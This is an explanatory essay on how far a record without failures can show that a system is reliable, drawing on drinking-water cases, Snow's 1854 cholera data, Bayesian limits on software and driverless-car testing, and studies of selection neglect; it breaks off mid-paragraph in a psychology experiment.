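# Why people treat a system's track record as proof of reliability

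## The surviving-children argument and the terms for judging it

People often conclude that a system is reliable because nothing has gone wrong with it so far. For example, a hypothetical parent might say the tap water must be safe because the children have drunk it all their lives and are still alive. People reason the same way when they have to decide whether to trust other things they cannot easily inspect, such as a bridge or a piece of software. The children's survival is evidence, but how strong it is and what it shows depend on facts that such a parent usually leaves out.

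Owners of private wells make the argument in earnest. *Risk Communication and Factors Influencing Private Well Testing Behavior*, a 2019 review of 18 North American studies, includes one owner who saw no reason to test a well, partly because "None of us are sick", and another whose household had gone about fifty years without a test. In one of the studies, 66% of respondents said they had been drinking well water for years without any problem. *Fear, Efficacy, and Environmental Health Risk Reporting* describes a survey of 1,457 households in low-income communities, 559 of which judged their water on the basis that they had traced no health problems to it, one of the two most common grounds. For *Moringa as a household water purification method* (2022), Bancessi, Teodósio and colleagues held focus groups with 65 women in rural Guinea-Bissau, some of whom thought the water was safe because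 their ancestors had drunk it.

Survival alone is probably not most people's main reason for trusting their water. *Investigating public perceptions and knowledge translation priorities to improve water safety* (Roche, Jones-Bitton and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 618 households with private water supplies in Newfoundland and Labrador. Of the 339 who explained why they tested too rarely, only 1.8% mentioned that nobody in the household had health problems. Far more cited the absence of any sign of trouble: 12.1% said they had noticed no problems in general, and 27.4% said the water looked and smelled normal.

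### The steps of the inference

The parent has seen nothing bad, so they conclude first that nothing bad has happened, then that the water is good, and finally that it will stay good. Each of these three steps needs a premise that the parent does not state.

Moving from "I saw no harm" to "there was no harm" assumes that harm would have been noticeable, which may not be true of well water. Jones, Dewey and colleagues (2005), in *Public perception of drinking water from private water supplies*, point out that some waterborne illnesses clear up on their own and that others develop only after long exposure, as lead poisoning does. Residents may even become immune to a pathogen in their own well while visitors remain at risk.

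Concluding that the water is good because nobody was harmed assumes that bad water would probably have hurt somebody by now. Sometimes that is true. But most people who drink even heavily contaminated water survive any given month, so an uneventful month is roughly what one should expect whether the water is good or bad.

The last step, from good water now to good water later, assumes that nothing relevant will change. Several people in the focus groups that Jones and colleagues ran in Hamilton, Ontario, tested less often because their earlier results had been clean. A clean test is much better evidence of safe water than a surviving child, but it only describes the water on the day of the sample.

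A change in conditions had already led to an outbreak of illness in Walkerton, a town of about 5,000 people in the same province. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators* found that the men who ran the waterworks believed the untreated water was safe and often drank it at the wells. Staff liked the raw water at Well 7, a deep well, because it was "cold, clear, and clean", according to the Walkerton Inquiry. On 9 May 2000 they turned Well 7 off, and Well 5 became the town's main source. Over five days that week, 134 mm of rain fell. It washed manure from a nearby farm into a town well, and the contamination overwhelmed the chlorine at Well 5. More than 2,000 people fell ill and seven died, according to a Scientia article on the water-safety researcher Steve Hrudey.

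Years of drinking at Well 7 were evidence about that well, but poor evidence about a different well after a week of heavy rain. Relying on that experience was not the only cause of the outbreak. The Walkerton Inquiry put more weight on the operators' failure to measure chlorine daily and on the manager's concealment of bad test results, but it said their confidence in the raw water helped explain two decades of poor practice.

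### Terms

A **track record** is the observed history of a system's successes and failures, as known to the person judging it, so two people can have different track records in mind for the same tap. **Reliability** is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. It doesn't depend on who is judging the system. **Operating conditions** are the inputs, environment and manner of use under which somebody gathered a record or the system will run. **Capability** is the lasting property of a system or person that produces success, as opposed to chance. For example, a waterworks has capability if its water is safe because the chlorinator works, but not if the water is safe only because the spring season happened to be dry.

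Calling water "safe" is a claim about reliability too. According to Scientia, Hrudey defines safe as a level of risk so low that an accurately informed person need not worry about it. Safe water therefore still carries some risk, and the argument is always about how small that risk is.

Two more terms come from probability theory. The **prior** is the probability that a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The **likelihood ratio** is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

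odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If B stands for bad water, G for good water and E for the evidence, the same rule reads:

P(B | E) / P(G | E) = [P(B) / P(G)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | G)]

Here P(E | B) means the probability of the evidence given bad water. Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence was equally likely on both views. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence should change someone's belief.

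The parent has considered P(E | G), since the children will of course be alive if the water is good, but not P(E | B), the chance that they would be alive even if it is bad. Suppose the worry is a poison so strong that it would kill each child with a probability of one half. If the children's fates are independent, the probability that all three would survive bad water is only 1/8. Even odds that the water is bad would then fall to 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%. The parent therefore has a good argument against a poison that strong, but most real worries about tap water involve nothing so deadly.

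### One household in the cholera of 1854

The missing half of the ratio is usually hard to find, but it is available for one historical case. In the 1850s the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company both piped water to south London, in many places down the same streets. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake up the Thames to Thames Ditton, clear of the city's sewage. Southwark and Vauxhall kept drawing sewage-contaminated water from the river at Battersea.

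When cholera returned in 1854, the physician John Snow traced which company supplied water to the victims' houses, as he describes in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*. Residents often didn't know their supplier, so he tested water samples for salt, because the Battersea water held about forty times as much as the other company's. He called this an experiment "on the grandest scale" because some 300,000 people, rich and poor, had ended up with one supply or the other without choosing it and mostly without knowing.

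In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow counted 1,263 cholera deaths in the 40,046 houses on Southwark and Vauxhall water, or 315 per 10,000 houses. The 26,107 houses on Lambeth water had 98 deaths, or 37 per 10,000. These totals are a bit less clean than one would expect from a natural experiment, because they combine the shared streets with districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall served, and Snow estimated the figures for the last three weeks in some of those districts from the first four. But the Southwark and Vauxhall rate was more than eight times the Lambeth rate, so it would still be higher even with a good deal of error of that kind.

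Suppose a family does not know which of the two suppliers it has and thinks them equally likely. Seven weeks pass and nobody in the house dies of cholera. What should the family conclude about its supplier?

At 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, at least 9,685 of every 10,000 houses on the bad water had no death (more, if some houses had several). On the good water the figure is about 9,963. The likelihood ratio for bad water against good is therefore about 0.9685 / 0.9963, or 0.97. If the probability of bad water starts at 50%, it falls to about 49%. After seven weeks of the epidemic without a death, the family has learned almost nothing about whether its water comes from the sewage-laden supply.

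The same method gives an answer for other things the family might have observed:

| What the household observes | Likelihood ratio, bad water against good | Probability of bad water, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No cholera death in the first seven weeks | 0.97 | 49% |
| No cholera death in all fourteen weeks that Snow tabulated | 0.91 | 48% |
| A cholera death in the first seven weeks | about 8.4 | 89% |
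| No cholera death in a year when London has no cholera | 1 | 50% |

The fourteen-week row uses Snow's totals of 4,093 and 461 deaths, which include a share of the deaths in houses where nobody established the water supply. Like the other rows, it counts each death as occurring in a separate house.

A single death gives the family much stronger evidence than a single survival. It takes about 75 households without a death to cancel the evidence from one household with a death. When even a bad system rarely fails, each success barely helps distinguish a bad system from a good one, so "it has worked every time" can be true but nearly worthless as evidence.

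The evidence is even weaker for individual people. Snow's later paper, *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, gives 47.2 deaths per 10,000 people on Southwark and Vauxhall water and 5.7 on Lambeth water. If children died at the same rate as everyone else, learning that a family's three children had survived would lower the probability that the family drank Southwark and Vauxhall water only from 50% to about 49.7%. Three survivors also cannot rule out a large risk to each child.

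The last row of the table is perhaps the most instructive. London had no cholera from late 1849 until August 1853. A family could have drunk the Battersea water for nearly four years without getting cholera and learned nothing about whether it would be safe once the disease returned, because neither good nor bad water would have given them cholera in those years.

Snow settled the question by comparing tens of thousands of households, which no single household could have done from its own experience. At the Lambeth rate, the houses on Southwark and Vauxhall water would have had about 150 deaths in those seven weeks, but they had 1,263. That difference is almost impossible to notice from inside one house, but across 40,000 houses it is too large for bad luck to plausibly explain. Snow also needed the Lambeth customers for comparison, because a count of deaths among Southwark and Vauxhall's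 customers alone would not have shown how many of them would have died on any water.

### Why experience still counts

David Hume made the most famous case against learning from experience in 1739. He argued that any inference from what people have observed to what they have not observed assumes that the future will resemble the past. Defending that assumption by saying it has always held so far uses the same kind of inference the defence is supposed to justify. Hume found no way to avoid this circularity, though he accepted that everybody reasons from experience and has to. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him.

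The best-known example of the problem comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Later writers usually make it a turkey before Thanksgiving, whose confidence is highest the night before its death. The bird correctly expected breakfast on every earlier morning. But its record covered only the mornings on which the farmer wanted it alive, and it did not know why he was feeding it. If it had known what farms are for, it would have drawn a different conclusion from the same meals.

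It is reasonable to learn from the past, and Snow's own conclusion rested entirely on past deaths. The parent's error lies in how much they infer from the children's survival, and under what conditions. A parent in a city with well-run treatment works is very probably right that the water is safe, but because of the treatment and testing, which belong in the prior. If that parent starts with a 1% chance that the water is bad, evidence as weak as one household's seven weeks in 1854 lowers it only to about 0.97%, so the children's survival adds almost nothing to the case that the water is safe.

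When conditions change, a track record can also make a system look less reliable than it now is. In 1849, when both companies drew from the dirty stretch of the river, the parish of Christchurch had a slightly higher death rate from cholera than neighbouring St Saviour. By 1853, most of Christchurch was getting cleaner water from the Lambeth Company's new supply. Snow reports 43 cholera deaths per 100,000 there that year, against 227 in St Saviour, which still had Battersea water. Someone judging the Lambeth Company by its 1849 record would have avoided the cleaner supply.

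The inference can fail in several ways. The record may be too short to exclude a risk that matters. The person keeping it may never hear about failures, and some apparent successes may have caused harm that nobody checked for. People judge rare failures badly from their own experience, count near misses as successes and mistake luck for capability. The conditions may change, as they did at Walkerton. A good record can also lead an organisation to trim its safety margins or a user to stop checking, so that the system in use differs somewhat from the one that produced the record.

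## How much a run without failures can prove

A system that has never failed may still have a real chance of failing next time. We can calculate exactly how large that chance could be, given the record, if each use either works or fails, the chance of failure is the same every time, and one use doesn't affect the next.

### The rule of three

Call the chance of failure on each use p. A single use then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a run becomes, so there is some value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

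(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Any higher failure probability would have made the clean record less likely still, and by convention statisticians exclude it "at 95% confidence". The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this comes very close to 3/n once n passes about 30. The shortcut is known as the **rule of three**, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

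For three surviving children, the exact formula rules out only risks above about 63% per child, so it can't rule out the poison from the earlier example, which killed each child with a probability of one half. (The shortcut is useless for so few, since 3/3 is 100%.) After 100 uses without a failure the limit is about 3%, and after 10,000 it is about 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many uses. A perfect score also matters less than people tend to think, since one failure in 10,000 uses would raise the limit only from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000.

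Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery, which was then spreading quickly. They used well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the record was compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. On the basis of one series, its surgeons had called the keyhole operation "the method of choice", which Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible after a single study. They also pointed out that a small series has a high upper limit on the risk because it contains little information, and that its patients were not necessarily in more danger.

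The rule uses only the probability of a clean record if the system is bad, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that the parent left out. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the true risk lies below the limit. Calculating that probability also requires a prior.

### From a limit to a forecast

The limit is the worst risk that fits the record reasonably well. Somebody about to use the system may care more about the chance that the next use will fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a formula for this in the eighteenth century, now called the **rule of succession**. After n successes and no failures, the next use succeeds with probability

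(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose that before the first use, every success probability q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n successes in a row, averaged over all values of q, is the integral of q^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of one more success after n, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

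After 100 uses without a failure, the rule puts the chance that the next use fails at 1 in 102, and after 10,000 at 1 in 10,002. After three children drink the water and survive, it gives a 20% chance that the water would kill a fourth, which is absurdly high for almost any tap. The estimate is so high because the prior treats all values of q as equally likely, which implies, before anyone drinks, an even chance that the water will kill the first child.

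How much does this assumption matter? Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, examined an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. A new agent comes out, and none of the first 167 patients has the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent. The estimate for the next patient depends heavily on what one believed beforehand:

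| Belief before the 167 patients | Estimated risk for the next patient |
|---|---|
| Every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely (Laplace) | 0.59% |
| A common alternative "neutral" prior, with more weight near 0 and 100% | 0.30% |
| About 0.15% on average, held as loosely as if it came from 28 patients | 0.022% |
| About 0.15% on average, held as firmly as if it came from 5,000 patients | 0.145% |

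Winkler and colleagues chose the third of these priors as a natural one for the example, and the other rows apply the same formula to different beliefs. Two people who both start from an average of 0.15% can end up with estimates that differ by a factor of nearly seven after seeing the same patients. The person with the loose belief thought the risk was probably close to zero but might be much higher, and 167 patients without a failure make much of that higher range unlikely. The person with the firm belief learns little from so few patients. The choice of a neutral prior can decide the answer when the data contain no failures, though it would hardly matter if they contained many.

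Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can also lead people to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taken at face value, that record gives a false-alarm rate of zero, which would have made it certain that she was ill. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000. Since only about 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder, that rate puts her chance of having it at about 2%. With a prior that drew on medical experts' advice, the best estimate of the false-alarm rate was 1 in 14,000, which put Casey's chance at about 5%, more than double the figure from the upper limit.

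### Why testing runs out

Some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible track record could show that they are. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the best-known version of this argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They start from an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has not failed yet.

Suppose the program fails at an unknown but constant rate of λ failures per hour. It then runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). The observer treats every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. After t failure-free hours, Bayes' rule gives each value of λ the weight t·e^(−λt), where the factor t makes the weights add up to 1. To find the chance of s more failure-free hours, average e^(−λs) over those weights, for λ from zero to infinity:

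∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is 1 in 11.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also considered an observer who already has beliefs about the program. Suppose the program should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but testers have time for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer can accept the program after a clean test only by starting with a 46% probability that it would last a million hours. The thousand hours of testing raise that to 50%, so the observer had nearly all of the confidence before the test began.

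The requirement for civil airliners is much stricter, at fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit makes sense because, by a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets it at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

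Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and even 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

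Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system handles one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing cover as many inputs as the system would receive in more than a million years of use. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot speed up its testing this way.

Finding and fixing faults during testing does not make the method work either. In one command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini followed through testing, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only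 about once in 5,000 years of running, so a program can contain many such faults and still have no recorded failures.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and found that its basic message still held. Cheaper and faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but testers now had to worry that their equipment might miss failures or feed in the wrong inputs. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for an earlier one at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that other writers kept attributing to them a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never proposed one, and they thought it would be absurd to apply the same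 limit to every system, because what testers can show depends on the system and on what else they know about it.

### Combining a record with knowledge of the design

Testing can support more modest claims. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system. If it handles 4,602 demands without a failure, one can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, since 0.999^4,602 is about 0.01.

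The calculation is sound if three assumptions hold. The demands have to be independent, so running the same easy case 4,602 times would not count. Different kinds of demand have to occur in testing in the same proportions as in real use. And the checker has to catch every failure, because a single missed one would invalidate the claim. Doubt about any of these assumptions lowers the 99% confidence, and more test runs of the same kind don't remove that doubt.

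The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s shows how engineers can work within such limits. The original plan required the software in the main protection system to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, according to Bishop and colleagues. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system without software could be trusted more than anyone had claimed. Nobody had to prove the stricter figure, because the designers had arranged the plant so that it did not depend on it. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on how the software had been made and analysed, and extensive realistic testing later supported it.

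After applying his rule to the sunrise, Laplace added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would have far more confidence than the count alone could give. Engineers have this kind of knowledge about many ordinary things. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes safely will almost certainly carry 20, so a few tests at high loads are strong evidence that it can carry everyday traffic. Software lacks this continuity. A program may handle a huge number correctly and fail on a particular small one, so Littlewood and Strigini thought design knowledge usually supports less confidence in a program than in a machine.

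Putting a number on such knowledge is hard. An expert might be 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, but unable to say anything about the remaining 1%. Bishop and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst that fits the expert's statement, an approach now called **conservative Bayesian inference**. Here the worst case is a 99% chance that the system fails on exactly 1 demand in 100,000 and a 1% chance that it fails every time. In general, if y is the claimed failure probability and x is the doubt about the claim, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

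(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy

For this expert the result is about 1 in 100, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt. Under the formula, engineers would have to be more than 99.9% sure of 1 in 100,000 before they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Some had argued that 99% confidence was enough.

A record is very useful here, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. We can see how much the record can add by combining it with a **probability of perfection**, the probability that the software contains no fault that could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice and mathematical proof are evidence for this probability, since they aim to rule out faults altogether, and that standards wrongly treat them as evidence for a particular failure rate.

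Suppose an expert gives the software a 90% probability of being perfect, says nothing about how often it might fail otherwise, and then sees 10,000 demands without a failure. If the software is imperfect, the worst case is a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand, because a much higher one would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would seldom matter. Even assuming that worst case for imperfect software, the overall chance of failure on the next demand is only about 1 in 250,000, compared with 1 in 10,002 by Laplace's rule. Over another million demands, Laplace's assumptions give only about a 1% chance of no failures. The expert's belief gives at least 90% for any number of further demands, because perfect software never fails.

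So the reply to the pessimists is mathematically correct. A record and a well-founded belief about the design can together support claims that neither could support alone. The weak point is the 90% figure. If it comes from the past success of a development method, the rule of succession applies to that method too, and justifying 90% for the ninth project would require all eight earlier projects to have succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had collected the relevant statistics, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

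### A record that grew large enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they were no worse. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers, allowing for some deaths, they would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

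Ten years later Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has a record on the scale of the smaller figure. In 2025 it published a study of 56.7 million miles with no human driver, in which Waymo found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. By the end of March 2026 the total had passed 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, according to Waymo (2026). The latest figures on Waymo's safety page run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles:

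| Outcome, regardless of fault | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Crashes with any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |

These differences are far too large to be due to luck. Kalra and Paddock's totals were huge because they assumed a small improvement in a very rare outcome. Injuries are much more common than deaths, and the actual improvement was about four times the 20% in their example, so a much shorter record was enough.

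The company compiled these numbers itself, but an outside analysis supports them. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not do the same analysis for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

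Waymo does not report a comparison for deaths alone, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's distance, with about a 5% chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just meet the usual standard for statistical significance. If Waymo's cars really cause 80% fewer deaths than that rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of a statistically significant result. The title of Zipper (2026), *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is still fair for deaths but hard to defend for injuries.

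The totals also mix many versions of the software. The safety engineer Phil Koopman objects to mileage arguments partly because every update could invalidate the earlier experience (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group to compare, and that it evaluates each release separately before deploying it. This is reasonable, but it means the case for the newest version rests on those evaluations as well as on the miles.

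### Records that look best just before a loss

Counting failures works well when all failures do roughly the same damage, but it can mislead badly when a system almost always does a little good and very occasionally does enormous harm.

An investment fund that sells insurance against a stock-market crash might earn 4% from premiums in a normal year and lose everything in a crash. If a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, the fund loses 1.2% a year on average (95% of 4%, minus 5% of 100%), so it is a bad investment. Yet it has a 60% chance of getting through its first ten years without a crash. After those ten years, an investor would see a 4% gain every year and no losses, a record that looks better than that of most honest funds.

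The fund is worth having only if the yearly chance of a crash is below about 3.8%, the point at which it breaks even. Ruling out a higher chance at 95% confidence takes 77 years without a crash. Ten years without one are still compatible with a yearly chance of up to 26%.

The fund's record looks best just before the crash, because every year until then adds another success. The risk of a crash need not grow over that time, and in this example it stays at 5% a year. But the amount at stake does grow. After ten years, 100 dollars left in the fund becomes 148, and the crash takes all of it. If the good record has attracted new investors, the fund can lose far more in a day than it earned in its whole history. Its past returns don't show how large that loss could be, but anyone who reads the insurance contracts can see it in advance, because they state what the fund must pay in a crash.

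## Failures that are filtered out of the record

Failures are often less likely than successes to enter the record, although the calculations so far assume that both are equally likely to. A **selection effect** is a distortion that occurs when some outcomes are less likely than others to be recorded. People call it reporting bias when witnesses pass on some outcomes more than others, and survivorship bias when the cases that failed are no longer around to count.

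### What a filter does to a success rate

Suppose a system succeeds on a share R of its uses. People report each success with probability a and each failure with probability b. Reported successes then make up aR of all uses and reported failures make up b(1 − R), so the success rate among the reports is

aR / (aR + b(1 − R))

Suppose a home repair works 90% of the time. Half of the people for whom it works recommend it online, and a tenth of the people for whom it fails report the failure. Out of 1,000 people who try it, 450 report a success and 10 report a failure. Readers of those reports see a failure rate of 2.2%, when the actual rate is 10%.

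The formula is simpler in odds, because the filter multiplies the true odds of success by a/b. Here successes are five times as likely to appear as failures, so the filter turns 9 to 1 into 45 to 1, and a reader who knew the ratio could divide by five to recover the true odds. Only this ratio matters, so if one user in a hundred posts a report whatever the outcome, the reports are few but unbiased. The filter can also make a system look worse than it is. Newspapers cover nearly every airliner crash and hardly any safe landings, so someone who judged flying by headlines would think it very dangerous.

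Collecting more reports does not correct for failures that go unreported. By the rule of three, 10,000 reports without a failure seem to put the failure rate at no more than about 3 in 10,000. But if people are 100 times as likely to report a success as a failure, the upper limit is about 3 in 100. If nobody ever reports a failure, any system that works at all will have a perfect record.

Someone who knows how failures were filtered out of a record can learn from what is missing. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a way to estimate how vulnerable each part of an aircraft was from the damage on planes that came back. If enemy fire hits every part about equally often, but the returning planes have few holes in their engines, then planes hit in the engine probably didn't return.

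### Parents who say theirs were fine

Parents often reassure each other by saying that they did the same thing with their own children, who were fine. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 parents with one child each have tried a practice that seriously harms 5% of children. The 950 parents whose children were unharmed have no reason to keep quiet, and one in five of them mentions it when the subject comes up. The other 50 may feel grief or guilt, or avoid such conversations, and only one of them speaks.

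A newcomer who listens to everyone who speaks hears 190 reassurances and, on average, one warning, so the practice seems to harm about 0.5% of children. The newcomer also has a 36% chance of hearing no warning. In that case, the rule of three would put the risk below 1.6% with 95% confidence, although the true risk is about 5%.

This filter misleads the listener much more than the speaker. Parents would have known if their own child had been obviously harmed, so their evidence is small but fair, apart from any harm they failed to notice. The listener has heard about many more children, but from a selected group of parents. Snow avoided this problem in 1854 by starting from death registrations, which included people whether or not their families wanted to talk about them.

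### Whether people allow for missing cases

Companies that sell investments use this filter deliberately. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. In its experiments, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as typical of the company's funds. Koehler and Mercer called this **selection neglect**. They thought people understood how selection works but did not consider which funds the advertisement had left out.

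*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) supports that explanation with an experiment. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed mostly numbers on the side the participant had guessed, and the participant knew this. Participants earned more money the closer their final estimate was to the true average.

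In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, which puts the average of all six at 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median estimate among the 74 people who faced this filter was 120. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers with a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their median estimate was 110.

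Few people consistently corrected halfway, even though the median of 120 gives that impression. Just over half of the participants were consistent enough across rounds for Enke to classify, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely. Lack of skill doesn't explain very well why people ignored them, because almost 80% of participants answered correctly when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers that were all above 100 or all below it.

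Correcting for the missing cases is sometimes hard in itself. In *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023), people could pay €1 to invest in a project that returned €3.40 if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and nothing otherwise. They saw one of the dice before deciding. They knew all of these rules and could also look at how other people's projects had turned out, but only the projects those people had chosen to fund.

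Those past results are misleading because the other investors saw different dice. If an investor's own die shows a 6, the true chance of success is 15%, so the project returns €0.51 on average and is a bad investment. Suppose the other investors fund a project only when their die shows 6 or more. Every funded project then has a second fairly high die, and among those where the investor's die would have shown a 6, 30% succeed. At that rate the average return is €1.02, so the project looks just worth funding.

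The best strategy is to invest only on a 9 or a 10, which is 20% of the possible rolls. In a laboratory experiment with 192 people, the average participant invested too often in every version, but how much too often depended on the filter:

| What participants saw of other people's projects | Share of rolls on which they invested, last five rounds |
|---|---|
| All projects, funded or not | 28% |
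| Funded projects only | 36% |
| Funded projects only, half of the other investors being a computer that funded only winners | 42% |
| Funded projects only, everyone seeing the same die | 29% |

The third row is a bit counterintuitive because people did worse when they learned from better investors. The computer saw all three dice and never funded a failure, so it filtered the record more strongly than a human could. The last row shows that a filtered record can be harmless. When everyone judges projects by the same die, the funded projects that showed a 9 are a fair sample of all projects that showed a 9.

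Barron and colleagues then ran a simpler version online, in nine variants with 1,000 people in total. To separate beliefs from a taste for gambling, they also offered each person lotteries with stated odds. One set used the true chances of success, and another used the chances the filtered record suggested. In the main variant, about 80% of people invested as if they believed the filtered record at least in part, and only 3% matched the true odds exactly.

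### What makes people correct

In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, people overlooked the selection of funds unless the advertisement made it obvious. For a large, well-known company, a reminder of the funds not shown in the advertisement was enough.

Enke also found that a reminder helped. When one added line told participants to pay attention to the numbers they had not been shown, median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 (fully correcting for the hidden numbers) to 1 (ignoring them). Six practice rounds, with the right answer revealed each time, made no difference. People neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. They were probably too busy with the arithmetic to think about what was missing.

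Leading questions and extra information didn't help the investors Barron and colleagues studied, though using two dice instead of three helped somewhat. It makes sense that this differs from Enke's result, because people who remember the hidden numbers in Enke's task only have to write down 70 for each, while people who remember the unfunded projects still have to solve a difficult probability problem. A reminder helps people who have forgotten about the missing cases, but it doesn't show them how many there are.

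People do better when they know how a sample was filtered and can reason about the filter directly. A belief about how a sample was produced is called a **sampling assumption** in psychology, and Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, argue that nobody can generalise from data without one. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested whether people use these assumptions sensibly. They told 225 people about a planet where a robot had collected small rocks, all containing a substance called plaxium. Half were told that the robot's claw could hold only small rocks, and the other half that the robot had used a camera to detect plaxium and had taken the first rocks that tested positive. The question was whether large rocks contained plaxium too.

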